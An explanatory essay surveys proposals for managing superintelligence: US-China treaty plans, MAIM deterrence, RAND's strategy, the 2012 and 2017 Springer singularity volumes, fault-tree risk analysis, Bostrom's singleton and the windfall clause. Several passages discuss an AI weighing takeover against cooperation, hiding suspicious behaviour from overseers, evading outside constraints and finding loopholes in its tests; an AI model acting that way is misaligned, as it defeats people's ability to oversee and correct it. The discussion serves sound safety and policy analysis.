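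He expects any deal to look more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than a treaty that requires little contact after leaders sign it. The two countries distrusted and spied on each other, but their staffs coordinated constantly. However, a common enemy was already attacking them, and many officials on both sides of a potential AI deal still do not believe that AI is a threat of that kind.

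### Hidden chips and better algorithms

A government that signs either agreement might secretly keep some chips. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The team also estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb implies that such a project would do research twelve to fourteen times more slowly than one with all the world's computers. Alexander says a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

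Open research would help such a project, because it could use what everyone else publishes. The Plan A co-author compared three levels of openness.

| Policy | Progress that a secret project could use | Safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all methods, but protect the finished models | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors see everything and publish what matters for safety | 24% | 40% |
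| Keep methods secret, with almost no reports from auditors | 7% | 0% |

He still prefers the first policy, because good decisions about safety depend on information. He puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is about to, at around 20 per cent. A colleague puts the chance that the deal breaks down or gets seriously worse within ten years at about 50 per cent.

If that risk is the same every year, it is about 6.7 per cent annually, and a deal has only an 18 per cent chance of surviving for 25 years. Plan A gives this as its main reason for using the time to develop AI further instead of stopping. Alexander points out that the New START nuclear treaty lapsed in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. But a treaty may become more stable with age, as governments get used to it and build institutions around it.

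Chip counts would matter less if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one critic argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. He noted that the companies now leading the field got the transformer through open publication. He wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading dangerous results, as governments already have for nuclear weapons research.

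A member of the Plan A team replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that limiting speech is generally harmful. The plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and it relies on additional chips for most of its progress because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas. Another participant thought that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If he is right, a small laboratory is unlikely to find the critical method alone.

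A different commenter asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else. These two governments are the most able to use such an algorithm, and each could then run a superintelligence without the other's knowledge. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad, and said he mainly wanted more time before it happened.

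Another proposal in the same discussion reverses Plan A's approach. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue, though more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Its supporter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Nobody would have to inspect research on algorithms, but the chips each party is allowed to keep would become more dangerous every year as algorithms improved.

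### The benefits people would give up

MIRI's agreement would end most progress in general-purpose AI for as long as it lasted. Scher and colleagues admit that this means giving up useful abilities and the American lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies these losses. Existing AI would remain available, and businesses have not yet made full use of it.

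Plan A requires a smaller sacrifice, its supporters say. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. Only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs in 2036–37, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend". Alexander promises a cure for cancer by 2035, sooner than many opponents of regulation expect from an unrestricted market.

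These benefits depend on the same forecasts as the danger. If experts in 2035 are much better than AI at most work, there will be little extra growth to share. Alexander says that in that case he is "wrong about everything" and the plan doesn't matter much. But the plan would still have required years of inspections, chip restrictions and expensive data centres in foreign countries.

He also warns, much as Bostrom did in 2002, that waiting has its own dangers, such as a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented. How long a delay is worthwhile depends partly on how likely people think these disasters are.

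### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology executive) proposed that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, an arrangement they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one country seemed close to dominating the rest, a rival could disrupt its training runs with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would gain by seeking dominance.

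Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this situation might be stable if governments maintained it by explaining in advance how they would respond to each step by a rival, building data centres far from cities, and letting others see enough of what happens inside them. They also wanted states to track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists.

MAIM needs less cooperation than a treaty, but it depends on governments judging correctly how close a rival is to dominating them. Suppose a government thinks being dominated would be five times as bad as the war an attack might cause. It should attack once it believes the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. If the government puts that chance at 30 per cent but its rival honestly puts it at 10 per cent, the rival will carry on and be surprised by the attack. A treaty with inspectors would give both governments much of the same evidence.

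The threat also has to work before the rival builds superintelligence. A country that has lost a city to nuclear weapons can still retaliate from its submarines, but one that waits until a rival has superintelligence may be unable to do anything. Because research inside a company can speed up over a few months, governments may have little time to notice, decide and act.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as probably the most widely discussed answer to this kind of instability. Other proposals have borrowed from it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz calls the destruction of data centres under Plan A a version of MAIM. Unlike in MAIM, the countries would agree on the procedure beforehand and each could destroy its own computers, so fewer missiles would be needed.

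### RAND's case for keeping options open

Both treaties are based on the assumptions that superintelligence is dangerous and that rivals can agree to wait. The American research organisation RAND has proposed a strategy for a government that is unsure of either assumption. Under its "Freedom of Action" plan, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the United States would spend money now so that it could choose among several policies later. The money would fund AI safety research, ways to monitor AI projects at home and abroad, and technology for verifying a possible agreement.

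RAND's choice of policy depends on five questions.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences |
| Can humans and advanced AI live together in a stable way? | Building and using advanced AI becomes more attractive |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperative plans become possible |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead and keep it? | Acting alone may make sense |
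| Can technology controls stop a rival's project? | Deterrence becomes possible |

MIRI's plan is consistent with answering yes to the first and third questions and, for now, no to the second. MAIM works only if the answer to the last question is yes. Plan A is more hopeful than MIRI about living with advanced AI, provided that people have enough time to make it safe.

Other researchers at RAND take a similar view. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to give priority to avoiding a strategic disaster and leaving decision-makers as many choices as possible, rather than concentrate on winning the race or restrict its speed. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people need enough stability between rival states to build a society in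 which humans keep real influence alongside AI.

Arms control may not remain possible while governments wait for more evidence, which weakens the case for waiting. Scher and colleagues warn that chips are spreading, that governments may build secret facilities, and that better algorithms make small computers more dangerous. A government that wants to keep a treaty possible would therefore have to start tracking chips and paying for verification devices well before it decides whether to sign one. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes.

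### The US-China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

Scher and colleagues would begin their staged plan with confidence-building measures of this sort. An incident channel could help one government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. But neither government would learn from it how many chips the other has or what it uses them to train, and both treaty plans depend on that information.

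## From "is it true?" to "how should it be managed?": the Springer volumes of 2012 and 2017

Many of the people behind these proposals wrote for one of two books that Springer published in the same series, in 2012 and 2017. The editors of the 2012 book wanted to find out whether the idea of an intelligence explosion could withstand scientific criticism, while the editors of the 2017 book mostly accepted that an explosion might happen and asked what people could do about it.

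A computer scientist and three philosophers edited the first book, *Singularity Hypotheses*. In it, Eden, Moor and colleagues observed that an excess of speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the rigour of the whole subject. They wanted essays that restated the singularity as a coherent, falsifiable claim and worked out its likely consequences, especially any risk to human existence. The publisher dates the book to 2012, though it went on sale in April 2013.

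In *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, Callaghan, Miller and colleagues (2017) looked for steps that society and engineers could take to make the outcome good. Miller had studied the incentives of AI investors, and Armstrong, another of the four editors, had co-written "Racing to the Precipice".

| | 2012 volume | 2017 volume |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the singularity a testable claim, and what would follow from it? | How can people steer towards a good outcome? |
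| Essays, besides the introduction | 19 | 13, and a reprint of Vinge's 1993 paper |
| Printed commentaries | 21 | None |
| Part for sceptics | Six chapters | None |
| Length | 441 pages | 261 pages |

### Essays with critics attached

The 2012 book, titled *The Singularity Hypothesis* on one editor's contents page, follows almost every essay with a short commentary, often by someone likely to disagree. Hanson commented on two essays, and the philosopher Colin Allen commented on Yudkowsky's. Kurzweil and Vinge responded to the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thought a singularity was impossible. Modis commented on the essay by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson.

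With this arrangement, readers met an objection as soon as they finished an essay, but the essayists did not reply to their critics. Hanson and Yudkowsky, by contrast, had answered each other for weeks, long enough to discover that they disagreed about farming and writing as well as computers.

### Safety research has to finish first

Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", was the book's main case for taking the explosion seriously. It started as an abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in which Salamon and Bostrom (2011) planned to set out the assumptions behind an explosion, the evidence for them and why it matters. Muehlhauser later replaced Bostrom as co-author. He invited public comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* while the chapter was still under peer review.

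Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow it. They also argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but that a controlled one would benefit people enormously.

Their case for the second claim rests on software's advantages over brains. Signals in human nerves travel at no more than about 75 metres per second, and nobody can move a brain onto faster hardware. An AI can run on more computers, copy itself in minutes and edit its own workings, and its copies can all share one goal. An AI that only matched a human researcher could therefore soon become a very large research team.

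To make a controlled explosion more likely, they recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capabilities, so that people know how to build a safe superhuman AI before they can build an unsafe one. This extends Bostrom's idea about the order of inventions to the order of discoveries.

"Outpace" can mislead, because safety research could grow faster than capability research and still finish too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety takes 2,000 researcher-years and superhuman AI takes 100,000. If 50 people work on safety and 5,000 on capability, safety takes 40 years and superhuman AI takes 20. Hiring 50 more safety researchers would cut safety's time to 20 years. Slowing capability research to 40 years instead would require 2,500 researchers to stop work, which helps explain why Muehlhauser and Salamon's plan is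 easier to start than Joy's.

The calculation assumes that extra people can do the safety work early. But some of that work may have to wait until there are powerful machines to study, as Goertzel argued against Yudkowsky, and hiring people early would not help with that part.

The two kinds of progress are also hard to tell apart. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the example of better communication networks, which might expose more machines to a dangerous AI or might be harder to attack. A clearer case began in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. Companies later used this method to turn raw language models into popular chatbots, which brought huge investment into capability research.

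### The sceptics

Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, argued that no natural process grows exponentially for ever. Growth that looks exponential turns out to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is

x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−at)),

where *M* is the ceiling and *a* sets the speed. Early on, this is almost the same as the exponential curve M·e^(at). When growth has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling, the exponential is only about 1 per cent higher than the S-curve. At 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 11 per cent higher, and at half the ceiling it is twice as high.

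Modis thought the two curves were already separating, which would leave room for only about ten times the growth achieved so far. He pointed to signs of slowing in American output, computer chips and the number of internet users. He also noted that if Kurzweil's exponential continued, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century.

Nothing of that kind happened in 2025, so Modis was right about that extrapolation. He was wrong about the internet, which has more than doubled its users since he wrote. Such forecasts are difficult because data from far below the ceiling fit almost any ceiling equally well. Knowing that growth must end therefore does little to help predict when it will. Good's argument does not depend on Kurzweil's curves, because it concerns what happens once machines do the research.

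Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists at the University of Messina, called their alternative "the slowdown hypothesis". They found none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling, but they read the recent history of neuroscience and AI as evidence that progress slows as researchers get closer to human-like intelligence. This is a reasonable worry about any plan to copy the brain, but it applied less well to the route companies took, because large language models gained broad abilities without anyone first working out how the brain produces them.

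Two other chapters compared belief in the singularity to religion. In one, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the hope of living forever as software was science or faith. One difficulty is that a computer could run two copies of the same person, who would then lead separate lives and could not both be the original. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider this mostly irrelevant to safety, because copied minds could help guard against dangerous AI even if none of them were conscious or the same people as the originals.

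Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello went further and compared the singularity to the miracles of Christian doctrine, as an event that is weighty, unseen and distant in time. People can support belief in such an event with a proof from accepted premises or with observations. They found that the case for the singularity failed on both counts, and concluded that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They did not conclude that the singularity will never happen.

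Their criticism applies to anyone who is certain of a date, but much less to someone who only wants to prepare. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare AI with asteroids. If an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth once every 100,000 years, the chance of an impact in the next century is about 0.1 per cent, and most people still think the subject deserves study. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 5 per cent chance has a stronger reason to study it, and that reason does not depend on faith.

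### The AAAI panel

The part on scepticism opens with a reprint of an interim report issued in August 2009 by the chairs of a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers. The society's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had asked the panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for gene-splicing in 1975.

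The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They also suggested explaining to the public why these outcomes were unlikely. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis, writes that the hypothesis "drew the panel's ire", which is stronger than the report's wording.

Yet the panel recommended some of the same work as people who worried about an explosion. Its members saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, so that fewer behave unexpectedly. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different forms were. Modis and the Bringsjords had mainly attacked the forecast. The panel also doubted it but still wanted precautions.

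The panel's scepticism carried weight because its members knew the field well, but their short report gives few reasons for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that experts disagree widely about AGI timelines and have a poor record of predicting them. This is reason to distrust confident dismissals as well as confident predictions of when AGI will arrive.

### A catalogue of responses

By 2017 there were enough proposals that readers needed a catalogue. Kaj Sotala, then at MIRI, and Yampolskiy had published one in the journal *Physica Scripta*. It became the first two chapters of the new book, one on risks and one on responses. They sorted the responses into measures for society, external constraints on a machine, and constraints built into its design.

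They held that a complete plan must either make nearly all advanced systems safe or stop the unsafe ones from doing great harm, a standard much like the one Turchin's group later set for a "global" solution. The table gives their verdicts.

| Response | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Rejected | It requires confidence that AGI is remote or harmless, that early work is useless, or that extinction would not matter |
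| Fit AI into law and the economy | Not enough alone | Society would need safe machines to restrain the unsafe ones |
| Regulate research | Supported, with doubts | An AI arms race would be one of the worst possible situations |
| Enhance people, or copy minds into computers | Could buy time | Purpose-built machines would probably overtake them |
| Give up AGI research | Not viable | Nobody has permanently given up a technology with so many uses |
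| Constrain the machine from outside | Useful for weaker systems | A superintelligence would probably get round the constraints |
| Build AI that only answers questions | A stepping stone | Owners could easily let it act, and would want to |
| Have the machine learn human values | Best long-term hope | It allows for how complex those values are |
| Model the machine on the human mind | Possible second choice | It may be easier to build, but also less reliable |
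| Shape behaviour by evolution or reward | Unworkable | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations |
| Prove mathematically that changes are safe | An essential tool | Nothing else gives high confidence, though a proof is only as good as its assumptions |

Hanson's plan to rely on law and property belongs in the second row. Its supporters argue that machines would gain more by trading with people than by harming them. Sotala and Yampolskiy respond with the example of British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. A machine could also respect people's property while tricking them into bad bargains.

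Sotala and Yampolskiy's reason for rejecting a ban is less convincing. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had cited China, which gave up ocean voyages in the fifteenth century, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the seventeenth. They reply that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. But those reversals took centuries, and someone who wants thirty extra years for safety research does not need a permanent ban. The better objection is that Japan did without guns while it kept most foreigners out, and no country developing AI could isolate itself in that way.

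They also considered how governments might start to regulate AI. Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt had suggested that this might take an "AGI Sputnik", a technical achievement that makes the prospect of AGI obvious to everybody. But full AGI might follow soon afterwards, and arms control treaties take a long time to negotiate. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was arguably such an achievement. Nearly four years later, the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue but have no treaty.

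Sotala and Yampolskiy gave only a few sentences to limiting computer hardware, the idea that now dominates plans for an AI treaty and on which MIRI's 2025 draft agreement depends. The writer Gwern Branwen had observed that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret and which governments could regulate. Sotala and Yampolskiy classed this as a form of giving up technology, and they rejected all proposals of that kind. Anthony Berglas, who had also supported hardware limits, told them he no longer thought such limits could work.

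For outside constraints, they recommended cheap, ready-made software for confining a machine, as a first line of defence that even a careless team might use. They were wary of using machines to monitor other machines, because that works only if most of the monitoring machines are safe.

Some designs would make a machine easier to control without improving its goals. One is to have it care little about the future. If a machine halves the value of any reward for each day it has to wait, a million points in 30 days are worth about 0.001 points today, so it would choose one point now over a month-long plan to seize power. Such a machine could still do harm through a series of short-term steps, and it would not care about humanity's long-term future.

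Another design, from Shulman, gives the machine a goal that is easy to satisfy. Suppose its reward can never exceed 1, and it gets 0.99 for cooperating. A takeover would bring it 1 but has a 2 per cent chance of failing and leaving it with nothing, so the expected reward from a takeover is 0.98. The machine does better by cooperating, even though a takeover would probably succeed. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that if people can cut off the reward when they suspect misbehaviour, the machine has a reason to hide anything suspicious. They thought designs like this were worth studying but should not be relied on alone.

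They also expected companies to turn question-answering machines into ones that act. Firms had already handed decisions in high-speed share trading to software because people were too slow, and the same pressure would apply in war and business. This forecast has held up well. Companies sold chatbots that answered questions, and within about three years were selling agents that write programs and operate other software.

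Sotala and Yampolskiy's rejection of rewards as a way to instil values has had no such influence on the industry. Developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that this stays safe only while people can stop the machine from getting its reward in unintended ways. Today's systems often find loopholes in their tests, but people still control the training, so nobody yet knows what would happen if people lost that control.

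### A fault tree for catastrophe

Sotala and Yampolskiy judged each proposal separately, which does not tell a government how to divide its money among them. The risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum borrowed a tool for this, the fault tree, from engineers who study accidents in nuclear power stations. A fault tree shows the accident at the top and the events that could lead to it below, joined by AND where all of them must happen and by OR where any one is enough.

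Barrett and Baum drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself into a superintelligence and causes a catastrophe. The following example is much smaller than theirs, and all its numbers are invented for illustration. A catastrophe happens only if

- someone builds a self-improving AI (50 per cent), AND
- its goals are unsafe, AND
- nobody stops it in time (80 per cent).

The goals are unsafe if the builders take no serious precautions (30 per cent) or if the available precautions do not work (40 per cent). They are safe only if neither happens, so the chance of unsafe goals is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.8, or 23.2 per cent.

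| Intervention | What it changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.2% |
| Treaty | Someone builds the AI: 50% to 40% | 18.6% |
| Review boards | Builders take no precautions: 30% to 10% | 18.4% |
| Safety research | Precautions do not work: 40% to 20% | 17.6% |
| Emergency plans | Nobody stops it: 80% to 70% | 20.3% |
| Review boards and safety research | Both of the changes above | 11.2% |

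In this example, a government that can afford only one intervention would lower the risk most by funding safety research. Review boards and safety research together remove 12 percentage points of risk, more than the 10.4 points their separate effects add up to, because the boards require teams to use the precautions that the research improves.

The ranking depends on the inputs. If 70 per cent of builders take no precautions, the chance of catastrophe starts at 32.8 per cent. Safety research then lowers it only to 30.4 per cent, because most builders would ignore the results. The treaty lowers it to 26.2 per cent and becomes the better choice. Two people who disagree about the treaty can therefore find out whether they disagree about treaties or about how careful AI companies are.

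A fault tree doesn't provide the probabilities of its events, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate them. Simple trees also treat the events as independent. A race between companies would make people more likely to build the AI and more likely to skip precautions, so the true risk could be higher than the result of multiplying the separate probabilities. A tree built around one self-improving machine also leaves out catastrophes that people cause on purpose with an AI that obeys them.

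### Diminishing returns and the people who drive change

The 2017 book had no part for sceptics, but in it Andrew Majot and Yampolskiy argued that a self-improving AI might be less of a problem than some researchers thought, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In the earlier book, Loosemore and Goertzel had found Good's vision quite plausible in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They thought that research companies lacked capable researchers more than they lacked the means to run experiments. If so, machine researchers would remove the main obstacle.

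In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) conclude that human organisations could control AI, and that researchers should look for ways to do it instead of assuming it is impossible. This is close to Majot and Yampolskiy's conclusion, but the argument is different. It rests on a distinction between intelligence and "techne" (Greek for craft or skill). Human intelligence has barely changed over recorded history, but techne has improved a great deal and varies more from person to person. Machines would therefore overtake people in techne gradually, some people much earlier than others.

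Progress could be gradual at first and sudden later because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, most of the speed-up from automating research comes near the end. Automating half the work at most doubles the speed, but automating 99 per cent can make research a hundred times as fast, which is fifty times the speed at the halfway point. (They wrote ninety-nine times, but the rule they cite gives fifty.) Anthropic's 26 per cent is in the early range, where further automation adds little speed. Diminishing returns could still cancel the later jump, but evidence from the early stages would not show whether they will.

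In *How change agencies can affect our path towards a singularity* (2017), Ping Zheng and Mohammed Asif Akhmad argue that the direction of AI depends on interactions among "change agencies", which range from researchers and entrepreneurs to governments. Anyone who wants to control a singularity should therefore understand what motivates each of them. The same interactions could also lead to what Zheng and Akhmad call an "anti-singularity event".

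Their approach suggests asking whose behaviour any proposal has to change. McGinnis's grants would influence academic researchers, who now do little of the most advanced work. MIRI's draft agreement depends on two governments and on thousands of researchers who would have to give up their specialism. But a list of agencies does not show which of them has the power to overrule the others, and by 2026 a handful of companies and two governments had far more of that power than anyone else.

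### What became of the books

Springer's page for the first book quotes eight endorsements. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter was pleased that the singularity had finally become an acceptable topic for investigation. David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists, saw signs of a new academic field that might be called "Singularity Studies". The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regretted that the book left out the question of whether the kind of self-improvement a singularity needs might be provably impossible. Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so they are weak evidence of influence. Springer quotes none for the second book, edited by Callaghan, Miller, Yampolskiy and Armstrong.

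In 2013, Yudkowsky recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as a compact overview to read while waiting for Bostrom's book. Sotala and Yampolskiy also drew on the chapter repeatedly. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and soon became the standard reference. Researchers in the field that grew up afterwards called it "AI safety" and mostly avoided the word "singularity".

The influence of the 2017 book is harder to isolate because much of it had appeared before. The catalogue of responses was two years old, and Vinge's paper was twenty-four years old. MIRI had already circulated its agent foundations agenda, and one chapter collected blog posts by Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander (under his real name, Scott Siskind) and others.

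Several contributors went on to positions where they could affect policy. Muehlhauser led work on AI governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Horvitz started a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford in 2014 and later became Microsoft's chief scientific officer. At the University of California, Berkeley, Barrett helped write risk management guidance for developers of general-purpose AI. Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI. Most of the contributors already belonged to the small circle from which funders and laboratories later recruited, so the books probably did not cause these careers. The careers do show, however, that the circle's ideas reached people with money and authority.

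Both books largely missed that powerful AI would come from large companies training general models on enormous amounts of data. Muehlhauser and Salamon came closest, noting that speech recognition and translation had improved most through huge collections of examples, but they treated data as one of several things that might speed up AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another contributor to the 2012 book, was already training neural networks that won pattern-recognition contests. Three weeks after the second book appeared online on 22 May 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that made today's language models possible.

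The omission affected their advice on management. Authors who imagined a small team with a clever program expected AI research to be easy to hide, so they put most of their hope in the machine's design rather than in inspection.

More recent work also covers problems other than a machine escaping control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, considers AI that compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. They expect this to force a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, races for resources in space, the treatment of digital minds and autocracies that rule with the help of AI. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants would not prevent such an autocracy, and could make one possible.

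## Who should hold the power? Bostrom's singleton and common good principle

Engineers who can make a superintelligence obey still have to decide whom it should obey. Good suggested the United Nations, and Yudkowsky proposed that it follow the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive. Bostrom began with a more general question, asking what would change if the world had one highest authority of any kind. He later asked what a project about to become that authority would owe everyone else.

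### The singleton

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

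The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. Bostrom's examples include:

- a democratic world republic, or a world dictatorship;
- a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, which might stay almost invisible and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security;
- a set of values that all advanced cultures come to share;
- a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, so that once enough people follow it and can spot those who don't, everyone else gains by joining.

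In an earlier email, Bostrom (1998) stressed that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones.

All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races and stop a race to colonise space in which competitors burn up resources that everyone might have used. It could also prevent one group from using a technological lead to dispossess the rest. In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, a singleton could order every team to take full precautions.

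The main risk of a singleton is that it could be badly governed. When one of many states is badly governed, its people can emigrate or copy their neighbours, and its rivals may overtake it. A singleton has no neighbours or rivals, so these remedies are unavailable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. On average, a tenth of humanity would live under tyranny whether the world had a singleton or ten equal and independent states. But the chance that all ten states are tyrannies at once is one in ten billion, so people would almost always have a free society to flee to or imitate. With a singleton, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under tyranny and has no such alternative. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control might make such an order permanent.

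Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from hunting bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. The recent evidence is mixed, because the number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* examines a faster route, in which one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to dominate the world completely. Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how long it is compared with the takeoff. Suppose a project is four months ahead, about as far as the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in launching a first satellite. If takeoff lasts a week, the project finishes before its nearest rival starts. If it lasts ten years, the rival goes through almost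 all of it alongside the leader and has plenty of time to copy, buy or steal what it lacks. Bostrom took the prospect of a single winner seriously because he thought a fast takeoff more likely than a slow one.

A winner might not use its advantage. The United States, for example, had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world. Bostrom replied that human governments hold back partly because they are unsure of success, divided among themselves or troubled by scruples. A machine with a simple goal and good reason to expect victory might have none of these restraints.

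### Collaboration and the common good

Bostrom therefore wanted rival projects to work together. Collaborators have less reason to hurry, can spend more on safety and are less likely to fight. They can also pool their ideas about control, and more people share in the result. He wanted collaboration to begin early, while nobody knows who will lead, because a clear leader has less to gain from it.

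However, partial collaboration can backfire if it narrows the gap between teams without also reducing their rivalry. If the second team learns the leader's methods but keeps competing, the leader has less time for precautions. In the race model, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5 raises the risk of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent.

The book also proposes a common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom reasoned that everyone bears the risk, so everyone should share the gains, which could be so large that even a small part would make each person rich. He hoped researchers and companies would adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and that governments would later write it into laws and treaties. The principle does not specify who decides what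 benefits humanity, so a dictator could sincerely claim to follow it. Coherent extrapolated volition is one attempt to answer that question.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more selfish reason to promise early. The United States and China could agree that whichever of them wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. For example, if the value of resources grows with the square root of their amount, the guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 45 per cent of the value of having everything, while the gamble is worth only 20 per cent. This reason to share disappears once a country has won, because it would then only lose by sharing.

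The argument fails for a leader who values each additional unit of power as much as the last, because that leader would be indifferent between the two offers. The argument also requires that the winner be unable to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries might one day build the terms of a treaty into their automated armies in a way the other side can check, but nobody has done this.

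### The windfall clause

*Superintelligence* suggests, for example, that a company could promise early on to distribute any annual profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars, to all of humanity. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with the Future of Humanity Institute, developed this into a proposal for a windfall clause.

Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with brackets set as shares of world output. A company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. The table applies these rates to a world with 100 trillion dollars of output and eight billion people.

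| Annual profit | What the company owes | Total payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 1% of $400 billion | $4 billion | $0.50 |
| $5 trillion | 1% of $900 billion, plus 20% of $4 trillion | $809 billion | $101 |
| $20 trillion | 1% of $900 billion, plus 20% of $9 trillion, plus 50% of $10 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $851 |

The promise costs a company little to make. If the company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $5 trillion in some future year, the expected cost of the promise for that year is about $800 million, and the company gets the goodwill immediately.

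Collecting the money would be harder, because a company that reinvests everything may report no profit, and one with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore a court. The clause also requires a company to share only its money, not its control. After paying its 809 billion dollars, the company in the second row would still have about 4.2 trillion left, roughly four-fifths of what the US federal government collects in a year.

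### The decentralised alternative

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann treat central solutions as a danger in themselves. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, firms and machines that pursue many different ends. Most of its activity consists of voluntary exchanges, which people enter because they expect to gain, so it tends, imperfectly, to move in directions that make some people better off and nobody worse off. In their view, a machine with one designed goal would replace all this with its designers' answer to questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years.

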